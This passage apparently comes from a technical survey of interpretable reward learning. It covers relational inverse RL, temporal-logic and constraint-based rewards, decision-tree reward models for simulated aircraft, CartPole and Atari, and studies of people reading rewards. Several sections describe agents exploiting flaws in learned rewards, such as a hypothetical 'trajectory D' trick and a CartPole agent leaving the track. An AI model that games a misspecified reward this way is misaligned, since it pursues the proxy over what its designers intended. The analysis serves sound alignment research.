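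Learning a reward helped most clearly when the environment changed. The agent learned by trial and error from the learned reward, starting from the classifier's scores. After 50,000 steps, one block became immovable, so the agent had to build the tower on top of it. The agent with the learned reward recovered a satisfactory policy, while the performance of direct imitation stayed low. The imitator could hardly have adapted, since it had no way to learn from the change and received no new demonstrations. An agent with a reward doesn't need new demonstrations, so this is the situation in which IRL is supposed to help.

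A tree of depth 2 adapted better than one of depth 4, and one of the learned stack rewards suggests why. It correctly gave the highest reward for waiting when only one block was clear, but it also penalized putting blocks on the floor, especially when the tower was finished. That penalty is absent from the true reward. It reflects how the expert built towers, and it could discourage an agent that has to clear the immovable block first. A smaller tree has fewer splits with which to encode such penalties.

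### Earlier work and the case for imitation

Munzer and colleagues call their algorithm the first for IRL in relational domains, but others had already looked for rewards that still work when the environment changes. In 2010, Levine, Popović and Koltun published *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose algorithm starts from a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with "and". The resulting reward can be reused wherever the simple features have a meaning. With this algorithm, people don't have to guess the right combinations in advance, but they still have to supply simple features that work in the new environment.

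*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home* (2014) is closer to a counterexample. Its method learns rewards for a home in which objects appear and disappear, and it groups related objects so that a new object needs new features only if it fits no existing group. The reward is still a weighted sum rather than a set of rules with variables, so whether the 2015 algorithm was the first depends on what counts as relational.

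Natarajan and colleagues had argued against learning rewards when the policy is simple enough to copy. They gave the example of chess, where a beginner can easily learn a few good openings by imitation, but working out which opening moves maximize the chance of winning looks hopeless. In the blocks world, whether the policy or the reward is simpler depends on the task. The action values for unstacking are trivial, and direct imitation did better than the learned reward when both were trained on fifteen blocks. For stacking, the reward is much simpler than the policy.

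### Adding the order of events

Few researchers have built directly on the 2015 algorithm. In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) found that hardly anyone had systematically studied how to learn rewards that apply across environments. They wanted rewards that apply to any number of objects, as in the blocks world, and depend on the order of events, as temporal-logic formulas do.

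One of their examples, taken from earlier research, shows why a reward on single states can fail. An agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, and even the better route leads to the bad state with probability p. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty just over 0.16 is enough to produce the right behaviour if p is 0.1. If p is 0.3, the penalty has to be over 0.48. A penalty learned in the safer environment can therefore be too small in the riskier one.

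The method learns to rank states so that later states in a demonstration rank higher than earlier ones. It measures the fit with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A run through states ranked 1, 2, 3 scores 1, and a run through 1, 3, 2 scores (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. The reward for reaching a state depends on how it ranks against all earlier states in the run. The ranking is a function of relational concepts, such as how many objects of one kind the agent has picked up. The algorithm selects these concepts in order from simple to complex.

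Xie and colleagues compared this method with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that matches the average features of the demonstrations. Both learned perfect behaviour with p = 0.1, but only the new method still behaved perfectly when p rose to 0.3. In another test, a chief performed a ritual in three stages, taking all the torches from the first, some bamboo from the second and four pieces of clay from the third. Both methods found the right concepts and still worked when the number of objects changed. When the environment stopped enforcing the order of the stages, only the new method still followed it almost perfectly, with a τ of 0.96.

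The ritual has the same ambiguity as the unstack task. Every stage in the demonstrations held five objects of each kind, so "take all the torches" and "take five torches" fit the demonstrations equally well. The algorithm must therefore have selected the intended rule because of how it ranks concepts.

Xie and colleagues also collected 15 demonstrations of people folding clothes in a simulator. The learned reward led to sensible folds on garments with different outlines, though they show this with pictures and give no success rate.

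### Inferring what is forbidden

Sometimes we know an agent's goal but not the rules it follows to reach it. Drivers, for example, want to arrive quickly, but they also stop at red lights. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, take the reward as given and infer hard constraints, which are combinations of states and actions that the agent must never choose. Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint can't be outweighed by a larger reward elsewhere.

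The main difficulty is that demonstrations show only permitted behaviour. The algorithm creates examples of forbidden behaviour by working out what an agent would do if it didn't know the rules. In *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, Baert (2025) explains this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

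1. The algorithm finds the best policy without any rules. With three disks, this policy moves the smallest disk to the middle peg, puts the medium disk on top of it, moves the largest disk to the right peg, and then adds the other two. This takes five moves, while a legal solution takes seven.
2. It looks for the step that this policy is most likely to take but that no expert ever took. Here that is moving the largest disk while the medium one lies on the smallest. The algorithm marks this step as forbidden.
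3. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, finds a rule that excludes the forbidden steps and permits everything the experts did.
4. The algorithm removes every action that the rule excludes and starts again from the first step.

The third step saves a lot of work, because without it each round would forbid only one combination of state and action. The result would be a long list with no visible pattern. A rule about larger and smaller disks covers many combinations, including ones the algorithm hasn't yet considered.

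Baert and colleagues tested relational inverse reinforcement learning on the Towers of Hanoi and on two simulated road junctions, one with traffic lights and one where drivers give way to the right. The method produced compact sets of rules for both kinds of task. A new agent given the rules before training learned in fewer episodes and never broke a social norm during or after training. The rules also transferred to a junction that combined the two situations.

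The method assumes that no expert breaks a rule. If a recording includes somebody who tailgates, the algorithm will treat tailgating as permitted. It can also treat a legal move as forbidden because nobody happened to make it, and a general rule could spread this mistake to many other moves. Baert argues that people can catch such errors by reading and correcting the rules. That is plausible for a few short rules, but people also have to supply the background knowledge and vocabulary from which ILASP builds them.

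More recent work has moved back towards temporal logic. In later chapters of the thesis, Baert infers temporal formulas and reward machines from demonstrations, and *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal-logic constraints with a genetic algorithm that swaps parts of formulas.

### First-order temporal rewards (February 2026)

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, combine temporal operators with first-order conditions on the data in a state. People write these formulas themselves, so this is a way of specifying a reward rather than learning one. In ordinary linear temporal logic, "the robot is at box H123, which weighs less than 10" would be a single proposition, and somebody would have to program a detector for it. In their language, the condition is part of the formula:

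$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; \text{weight} < 10$$

A standard program called an SMT solver checks such conditions at every step, so no handmade labelling function is needed. A reader can see exactly what "at the box" means. The guards in Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have a similar advantage, but a first-order formula can also include "for all" and "there exists".

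The full language is undecidable, so no program can answer every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues restrict it by removing the operators that compare a quantity's current value with its value at the next step, so that each condition depends on a single step. The program can then replace each condition with a letter, translate the resulting temporal formula into an automaton, and use the solver to determine which letters are true at each step. This works as long as the solver can handle the conditions.

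The resulting rewards are sparse, so two methods are added to learn more from each run. The first, from Toro Icarte and colleagues, recalculates a step's reward for every other state of the automaton. The second, hindsight experience replay (HER), relabels a failed run as a success at reaching the place where it ended.

They tested the combination on four tasks with a simulated car in a parking lot, with 20 training runs per method. Only the combination learned the hardest task, which was to pass through two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given space at the right angle. On the easier tasks, it was the best or close to the best. On three tasks with a robot arm, no method consistently had the highest success rate, though the combination often learned faster.

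None of these tasks tests the relational side of the language. Their formulas contain only coordinates and angles, they never use "for all" or "there exists", and the number of objects is fixed. It remains open whether agents can learn well from a formula such as "every box is on a shelf".

The formulas do show what a reader can gain from having the conditions written out. With θ for the car's angle, the car counts as parked when

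$$|x - 0.18| + 0.2\,|y - 0.14| + 0.02\,|\sin\theta| + 0.02\,|\cos\theta - 1| < 0.0144$$

When a car is in exactly the right position, the first two terms are zero and the condition holds for any angle up to about 33 degrees, so a badly crooked car can earn the full reward for parking. A reader can work this out from the formula before training starts, which would be much harder if the condition were hidden inside a detector called "parked".

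## What the restriction costs in accuracy and performance

Restricting a reward model to a readable form can make it less accurate, and researchers measure this in three ways. They count how many preference labels the model predicts correctly, correlate its rewards with the true reward, or train an agent on it and compute the agent's return under the true reward. This return matters most in practice, and the other two measures don't always predict it.

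Suppose two reward models have learned from people's comparisons of trajectories A, B and C. Trajectory D is a trick that nobody has seen yet but that an agent could discover during training.

| Trajectory | True return | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Model 1 puts A, B and C in the right order, and its returns for them correlate perfectly with the true returns. Model 2 puts B and C in the wrong order, so it predicts only two of the three labels correctly and its correlation is 0.5. But an agent trained on model 1 will choose D, for a true return of 0, while an agent trained on model 2 will choose A, for a true return of 10. The correlations would show this only if the researchers included D, which would change them to −0.24 for model 1 and 0.70 for model 2.

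### Trees and networks in simulated aircraft

In 2022, Bewley and colleagues used all three measures on their simulated flying tasks. In Follow, the agent has to turn its jet around and join another in formation. In Chase, it has to stay close to a jet that turns at random, without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it has to approach a runway. The reward models could use 30 features, such as the distance to the other jet and the roll angle. Each kind of model had ten runs per task, and in each run an oracle gave 1,000 preference labels on 200 trajectories.

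Their main measure is the oracle regret ratio:

$$\text{oracle regret ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{model}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

All three returns are measured with the true reward. $G_{\text{true}}$ is the return of an agent with direct access to that reward, $G_{\text{model}}$ is the return of an agent that uses the learned model, and $G_{\text{random}}$ is the return of an agent that acts at random. If they are −100, −148 and −500, the ratio $(G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{model}})/(G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}})$ is 48/400, or 12%.

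The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets. Tests in preference-split trees are chosen by counting wrongly predicted labels, and those in variance-split trees by Bewley and Lecue's older criterion.

| Task | Neural network | Preference-split tree | Variance-split tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% (−1.0%) | 12.0% (5.7%) | 28.4% (15.8%) |
| Chase | −3.0% (−5.1%) | 4.0% (−1.1%) | 12.6% (6.5%) |
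| Land | 1.4% (−3.0%) | 5.0% (1.1%) | 6.2% (1.0%) |

The networks lost almost no performance. A negative ratio means the agent did better than the one with the true reward. This can happen because the agents planned only ten steps ahead, and a learned reward may guide them better than the true one over so few steps.

Percentages from different tasks aren't quite comparable, because they depend on how badly the random agent does. In Chase, the true reward subtracts 100 for every step below the safe altitude. If the random agent often flies that low, its return will be very poor and the other agents' losses will look small.

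On Follow and Land, the preference-split trees predicted more of the labels correctly than the networks, but agents trained on the trees' rewards did worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing the labels and learning a good policy are different problems. The label comparison favours the trees because it used the models' training labels, and the preference-split algorithm directly minimizes errors on those labels. On separate data, the networks' rewards sometimes correlated slightly better with the true reward than the trees' did, and sometimes no better.

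The trees look better in plots of the flights than in the ratios. On Follow, the agent with the best preference-split tree flew almost exactly like the agent with the best network, despite having a worse ratio. On Chase, the agent with the best preference-split tree dropped below the safe altitude in only 8 of 500 flights.

The measured loss in performance from using a tree can also depend on the agent and how long it trains. These agents planned with a learned model of how the aircraft moves, which let them finish training within 200 episodes. When Bewley and colleagues instead used a standard trial-and-error algorithm on the Follow task, it needed about 50,000 episodes and nine hours to perform as well. With this algorithm, the variance-split tree seemed to be the best of the three reward models after short training and the worst after long training.

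### Fewer labels and wrong labels

People give fewer and less reliable labels than an oracle, so Bewley and colleagues also trained the trees and networks on worse data. They reduced the number of labels or trajectories, made the oracle label some comparisons wrongly, and made it give less weight to the early part of each flight. With a quarter of the labels or trajectories, neither the trees nor the networks got much worse. Both tolerated labelling error rates of up to about 20%.

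The networks stayed ahead in most of these tests, but their lead tended to shrink as the data got worse, except in how well the models ranked trajectories when some labels were wrong. With five runs per setting, these results are decent evidence that trees are about as robust as networks, but weak evidence that they are more robust.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) reports exactly the same regret ratios, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds that the interquartile ranges for trees and networks overlapped on Chase and Land, so the small differences there could partly be due to chance. It also reports that the networks had three layers of 256 units and that an informal search was enough to find workable settings for the trees.

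### From CartPole to Atari

Kalra and Brown found no loss of performance on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The interquartile mean, which averages the runs after leaving out the lowest and highest quarters, was 200 for a differentiable decision tree (DDT) with either soft or hard output and 179.5 for a neural network. But three of the ten agents trained on the network's reward seem to have forgotten what they had learned, so the network's reward may have been no worse than the tree's. On the grids of handwritten digits, soft trees with interpolated leaves came close to the network.

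The results were much worse on two Atari games, Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships. Kalra and Brown used trees with three tests and four leaves, some trained with Frosst and Hinton's penalty on uneven splits. They compared these with T-REX, a deep convolutional network trained on the same kind of data. They trained ten agents on each reward and tested each agent in 100 episodes. The table gives the true game scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

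| Reward model | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard output | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft output | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard output | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
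| Neural network | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

The best tree reached 60% of the network's interquartile mean on Breakout and 37% on Beam Rider. These percentages overstate how well any one kind of tree did on both games, because the best tree used the penalty on Breakout but not on Beam Rider. With the penalty, the trees scored 29.3 on Breakout and 30.2 on Beam Rider. Without it, they scored 12.8 and 94.9.

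On Breakout, the mean gives the opposite ranking, with 83.5 for the tree and 58.3 for the network. A few very good runs probably raised the tree's mean, since its standard deviation is larger than the mean. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but with only ten agents per reward, neither number is precise. The ten agents also shared one learned reward, so the spread doesn't include the variation in reward from learning the tree again.

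The hard output wasn't always worse than the soft one. On Breakout without the penalty, it had a better mean and a better interquartile mean. On Beam Rider with the penalty, its mean was higher but its interquartile mean was lower.

These scores don't isolate the effect of using a tree. Each node had a single convolutional layer, so the trees were worse at recognizing images as well as more restricted in how they combined what they recognized. Without the penalty, inputs reached only two of the Breakout tree's four leaves, so it gave only two rewards. On Beam Rider, agents trained on either kind of model learned to avoid enemy ships without firing at them, so that comparison is between two failed rewards.

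### Why the cost varies

A tree gives every step in a leaf the same reward, so it fits some reward functions much better than others. Suppose a feature x runs from 0 to 1 and the true reward is also x. If a tree divides the range into k equal leaves and gives each one the value at its midpoint, the worst error is half the width of a leaf:

$$\text{worst error} = \frac{1}{2k}$$

With four leaves, the rewards are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the largest error is 0.125. The agent gains nothing by raising x from 0.76 to 1, because both values fall into the top leaf. Ten leaves would reduce the largest error to 0.05.

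The problem gets much worse with more features. Suppose the true reward is the average of d such features, and the tree divides each of them into k parts. The worst error is still 1/(2k), but the tree now needs $k^d$ leaves. With three features, a worst error of 0.05 requires 1,000 leaves. A tree with 20 leaves can't divide three features into three parts each, because that takes 27 leaves. If it divides them into two parts each, the worst error is 0.25.

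Using leaves of unequal shape doesn't reduce the number needed. Each leaf is a box, and this reward varies within it by the average of the box's side lengths. If that average is at most 1/k, the box's volume is at most $1/k^d$, so it takes at least $k^d$ boxes to fill the space. A weighted sum represents the same reward exactly with d weights.

The loss in practice is smaller than the worst case. An agent may never visit most of the boxes, and a rough reward can still lead it to the best action. Some features also matter too little to be worth splitting on.

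Trees represent thresholds well. A tree needs only one test to express the Chase penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, however many other features there are. A weighted sum of the raw features can't express this rule, because a positive weight on altitude would keep rewarding the agent for climbing after it passed 50.

This may explain part of the aircraft results. The true reward for Follow is

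$$-(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{tilt error})$$

where the tilt error is the angle between the two jets' upward directions. This is a weighted sum of three of the 30 features, which is awkward for a tree, and Follow is where the trees lost most. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear. In the table above, the gap between the medians for networks and preference-split trees falls from 12 points on Follow to 7 on Chase and 3.6 on Land, whose reward has the most terms.

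They also say that this needs further experiments, and the leaf count is a reason for doubt. The reward for Land has four threshold terms, but it also has eleven terms proportional to a feature, compared with three for Follow. Those eleven should be harder for a small tree to approximate. The thresholds may matter more than the other terms, or landing may be a task that an agent can do well with a rough reward. Nonlinearity alone doesn't help a tree either, since a smooth curve needs many leaves just as a sloping line does. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the oracle's reward.

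### Linear rewards as a simpler option

Bewley and colleagues describe linear rewards as easy to interpret but too limited for complex tasks, and present trees as a compromise between linear models and neural networks. But they didn't include a linear model in their comparison. On the Follow task, a linear model could have matched the oracle exactly with three weights, which are easier to read than a tree with 20 leaves.

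*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) argues that a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of features, is generally enough if the features are good, because the features can capture any nonlinearity. In Chase, for example, the reward is highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet. A linear reward can express this if the feature is the absolute difference between the distance and 20, rather than the distance itself.

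In this method, people list their objectives and ask why each one matters, which turns "avoid tolls" into "minimize cost". They then choose measurable outcomes, leave out redundant ones, and set the weights by answering comparison questions. Suppose somebody values a saved minute at between 0 and 1 dollar. The first question is whether they would pay 5 dollars to save ten minutes, and a yes means a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers locate the value to within a tenth of a cent.

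With n weights, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

$$n \log\left(\frac{nR}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where R is the size of the region of possible weights at the start and ε is the error that the user will accept. The paper contains proofs but no experiments. The method also has no allowance for mistakes, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the right weights.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a similar idea. Language models write a small set of features as Python functions, and the algorithm learns their weights from comparisons between imagined trajectories. An imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals, such as the number of critically ill patients and the level of lockdown. The three test tasks, each with two different true rewards, were setting pandemic restrictions, giving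 insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling cars on a motorway.

Here, Kendall's τ measures how closely the learned rewards' ranking of 500 test trajectories matches the true rewards' ranking. With 2,000 simulated labels, the linear rewards scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.71 and 0.74 on the insulin task. They also needed substantially fewer labels than a neural network that learned from real trajectories.

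The linear model had two advantages in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that linear models learn faster than networks in general. First, it received features that a language model had designed for the task, while the network received the raw observations from every step. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the linear method raw observations too, its scores fell sharply. Second, the simulated labels contained information about the test. The true reward can't score an imagined trajectory, so they produced the labels with a substitute reward that they had fitted to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories.

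They didn't train agents on the learned rewards, because training in these environments takes a lot of computation. They argue that τ measures alignment more directly, since it reflects how a reward ranks all the trajectories, not only the ones an agent produces. But the test trajectories came from agents training on the true reward, which had little reason to find tricks like trajectory D, so a learned reward could score well on this test and still train a bad agent.

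### Whether there has to be a trade-off

Some researchers doubt that a readable model has to be less accurate. Bewley and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who urged readers in the title of a 2019 paper to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One argument for this view is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a simple one may be among them, in which case choosing it would not sacrifice accuracy.

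The CartPole results fit this view, and so do Li's trees for judging text, which scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the ordinary models they started from. But the typical tree did worse than the typical network on all three aircraft tasks, and the gap on Atari was large. Agents trained on handwritten rewards also usually did better than agents trained with temporal-logic monitors. The loss in performance seems to be small when somebody has supplied meaningful features and the reward has a form that suits the model, and large when the model has to work from pixels.

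A second argument is that a small model may learn a better reward because it can fit fewer coincidental patterns in the data. Bewley and colleagues cite a finding by Tien and colleagues that reward models with more capacity run a higher risk of causal confusion. But DDTs with only three tests each still learned misleading rewards on CartPole, Breakout and Beam Rider, which is evidence against relying on small size. On CartPole, agents trained on the tree also did about as badly as those trained on the network when the cart started near the edge of the track. A smaller model can't make up for the lack of evidence about the edge in the training data.

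### What these experiments did not measure

The aircraft comparison used an oracle throughout, and Bewley and colleagues leave tests with real pilots to future work. The oracle's preferences follow a reward built from the same 30 features that the tree can use. A pilot might care about something that none of these features capture, and then even a very large tree would miss part of the reward. The simulated mistakes don't test for this, because they make some answers wrong without changing which features the right answers depend on.

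The models were also small. Kalra and Brown used trees with at most 16 leaves and suggest extending their approach to reward models for language models. Li used trees for text only as judges, so these experiments don't show how much worse a current language model would be if trained on a readable reward. A more capable model may also be better at finding answers that the reward overrates.

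## What people have found by reading learned rewards

Readable reward models often perform somewhat worse than opaque ones. To justify that loss, reading them should reveal faults that people would otherwise miss or find too late. Apart from the "unstack" rewards that worked for only one number of blocks, researchers have published detailed diagnoses for five tasks. A diagnosis is more useful if the agent's behaviour looked fine beforehand, and more convincing if a test confirmed the fault.

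### A missing test in CartPole

In Kalra and Brown's version of CartPole, the true reward was 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise. The preference labels compared recordings of an agent acting at random for 200 steps. Random actions usually tip the pole over long before the cart leaves the track, so the labels contained little evidence that the cart's position mattered.

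Kalra and Brown trained a differentiable decision tree with three tests and four leaves on these labels. Its only inputs were the cart's position and the pole's angle, so they could draw each node as a map with one input on each axis. The maps showed that the tree gave a reward of 1 for small angles and that its tests depended mostly on the angle. None of the maps had a clear boundary at 2.4 units, where the track ends, so an agent could leave the track and still collect the full reward.

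To confirm the fault, Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge of the track, between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre. The table gives ten agents' mean true return, out of a maximum of 200.

| Starting position | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

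The misalignment didn't show when the cart started from the centre, because the tree's agents kept it on the track just by balancing the pole well. The network had the same fault. Its mean of 20.7 was higher only because of a few unusual runs. Its interquartile mean was 8.8, about the same as the tree's.

Kalra and Brown argue that they could see the fault in the tree before training an agent, whereas they had to run the network's agents to find it. But the network had only the same two inputs as the tree, so they could have plotted its reward on the same axes and looked for the same boundary. The CartPole result is good evidence that reading a reward can expose a fault that normal behaviour hides, but it gives little reason to think the reward has to be a tree.

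The fault was also an omission, which is hard to spot without knowing what should be there. Kalra and Brown had written the true reward and knew that the recordings were biased. A reader without that knowledge would have had to notice that the learned reward left out the edge of the track.

### The corridor in RoboCar

In Bewley and Lecue's RoboCar task, a car has to drive past four obstacles to a goal that changes position in every episode. Here the behaviour looked wrong first. Agents trained on the tree from the survey of 62 people sometimes reached the goal, but at other times they made no attempt to and just stayed close to the horizontal line through their starting point. Bewley and Lecue read the tree to find out why. Slightly simplified, it was

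```
distance to goal < 1.16?
  yes: highest reward
  no:  distance to goal < 5.84?
         yes: smaller positive reward
         no:  y between −1.64 and 1.68?
                no:  penalty
                yes: facing away from the goal?
                       yes: reward
                       no:  penalty
```

The first two tests are sensible. The third penalizes the car for leaving a narrow corridor, which Bewley and Lecue attribute to causal confusion. The car always starts facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The people who labelled the recordings preferred those runs because the car reached the goal, but the tree also rewarded driving straight ahead.

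The last test rewards the car for facing more than about 124 degrees away from its goal. Successful cars had often turned away to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and been stuck against an obstacle for a long time. So when the algorithm shared each return evenly among the steps, facing away looked better than facing the goal. The algorithm could have used a test for touching an obstacle, which would have penalized the actual mistake, and Bewley and Lecue aren't sure why it didn't. They couldn't explain another test on the car's direction and attributed it to chance.

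Their explanation of the corridor is convincing, but they did not confirm it by learning a new tree from recordings with more varied starting directions. Their explanation of the last test has some support, because the test's two thresholds, −2.15 and 2.18 radians, are almost symmetrical about zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

No one could have predicted from the tree alone how badly the agent would do. The highest reward is at the goal, and a car that got there early could collect it for most of the 200 steps. But by episode 50 of 1,000, the agent had learned to avoid two leaves with negative rewards, and after that it explored little. Visits to the goal leaf increased until about episode 700 and then declined. An agent that explored more might have learned a much better policy from the same tree.

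Using a tree let Bewley and Lecue split the reward from every episode into the amounts from each leaf. They also turned two late episodes into short written reports of which leaves the car had visited. Both episodes were in the top 10% by learned reward, so their total rewards alone would have made both look like successes. In one, the car approached the goal as intended, but in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

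### Missing bricks and yellow flashes

For the two Atari games, Kalra and Brown used synthetic traces. In Breakout, the player scores when the ball hits a brick. The tree's root separated states with many missing bricks from states with few, and Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree detected hits. It had learned to reward states where bricks were already missing instead of the hits that removed them.

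They describe this as another silent misalignment, because agents trained on the reward still seemed to play as intended. They did not test these agents, as they had in CartPole, in a situation where the two rewards call for different behaviour. Such a situation arises near the end of a wall. Clearing the last brick makes a new wall appear, so an agent rewarded when bricks are missing would do better to leave that brick standing and keep the ball in play. The agents' average scores were much too low for them to get that far.

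In Beam Rider, the tree gave a reward of 1 when the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship but 0 when the ship had just been hit. The game shows a yellow flash both when a ship is hit and when the player loses a life, so Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree had failed to distinguish the two events. They spotted this before training any agents. The agents they later trained moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing.

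This confirms that the reward was faulty, but only weakly supports the diagnosis. If the tree rewards being about to hit a ship, an agent has a reason to fire. Neither the tree's agents nor the network's did, so the cause may be in the training data rather than in how this tree treats the flash. Kalra and Brown could have tested their guess more directly by erasing the flash from some frames, much as Michaud and colleagues erased the goal block from their pictures, and checking whether the reward rose.

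### Tracing a reward back to its labels

Bewley and colleagues give the most detailed reading, of a tree for Chase, the task in which a jet has to follow another jet. They chose the tree whose agent had performed best. It had 17 leaves and could use 30 features, too many to plot the reward as one could for CartPole. The true reward depends on four of those features, and the tree used all four in broadly the right way. It learned the altitude limit of 50 exactly.

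The learned reward did not capture the ideal distance from the other jet, which is 20. The lowest distance threshold in its tests was 43.3, so these tests could not distinguish a distance of 43 from one of 20, although the true reward differs by 23 per step. Bewley and colleagues suggest that there were too few comparisons between flights at short distances. The agent still did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, so its performance did not reveal this error.

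The tree also tested features that the true reward doesn't use, such as whether the jets were moving apart. This could be causal confusion, but an unexpected test isn't necessarily a fault. This one could be useful, because penalizing an increase in distance helps an agent that has to catch up.

Another odd leaf contained a single step from one flight. The flight was the eighth best of 200, and the leaf's reward reflected that, even though the other jet was more than 73 away at that moment. This is a weakness of sharing each flight's return evenly among its steps, because a leaf with one step receives that flight's average. Anyone could spot such a leaf by counting the steps in each leaf, without knowing the true reward.

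A tree can also explain the score of a particular flight, because the tests that a step passes or fails are the reasons for its reward. Bewley and colleagues did this for flight 191, one of the few that went below the safe altitude:

| Steps | What the tests show | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | The distance falls to between 43.3 and 73 | Rises gradually |
| 17–20 | The altitude is below 50 | Falls sharply |

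In their 2023 paper, Bewley and colleagues suggest that trainee pilots could use such accounts to understand their own mistakes.

One can explain the low reward for flying below 50 by tracing it back from the leaf to the flights in it, and then to their labels. The leaf for low flight contains 30 steps from four flights. Bewley and colleagues found 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered the neighbouring leaf for safe altitudes. The oracle had preferred the flight that avoided the low leaf every time.

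The same four flights lost all 49 comparisons and may have had other faults, so the comparisons aren't independent evidence about altitude. Here we can use the true reward to tell whether altitude was the reason. With human labels, somebody could check by watching the videos of the 49 pairs.

### Experiments with other readers

The people who made these diagnoses had built the models and knew the true rewards, including, for example, that the Chase tree should have had a test near a distance of 20. Even so, Kalra and Brown found their largest tree hard to follow, and interpreting nodes that take images as input always involved some guesswork. None of the experiments with outside readers used a learned reward tree to test whether other people would find the same faults.

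In 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* noted that there was no comprehensive way to measure how well people understand a reward. Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, which supports making rewards readable. But complete or nearly complete information also increased their workload, while simplified summaries reduced it for complex rewards.

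In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 non-experts tried to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The bars show predicted future rewards rather than the rule that produces them, so this is indirect evidence about readable reward models.

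In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict an agent's decisions. People given a tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people given a text description, and people given a program scored about 1.4 points higher. These trees described policies rather than rewards, so a reader could find the agent's next action by following one path. A reward tree gives the reward for a step, so the reader still has to work out which actions lead to the highest total reward.

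The most worrying results are for temporal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications for a grid-based game of capture the flag. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that would lose. Someone checking a temporal-logic reward has a similar task, because an agent may find any behaviour that satisfies the formula, including behaviour its designer didn't intend.

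On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve what they read, so they were usually right about valid specifications but usually made the more dangerous mistake of approving those that allowed a loss. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

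Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference, and neither did the specification's length or how deeply its operators were nested. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and they were especially prone to overconfidence.

People may still be able to read temporal logic despite the poor results, since most of the participants were new to it and ruling out every losing plan is much harder than understanding what a formula says. This may also be why decision trees helped people predict an agent's next action but didn't help them check a specification. Still, Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

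### From diagnosis to repair

Readable rewards are attractive partly because people should be able to correct them by hand. In CartPole, for example, someone could add a test that gives 0 whenever the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that edits a learned reward tree or formula and then trains an agent on the result. Kalra and Brown leave repairing faulty trees to future work.

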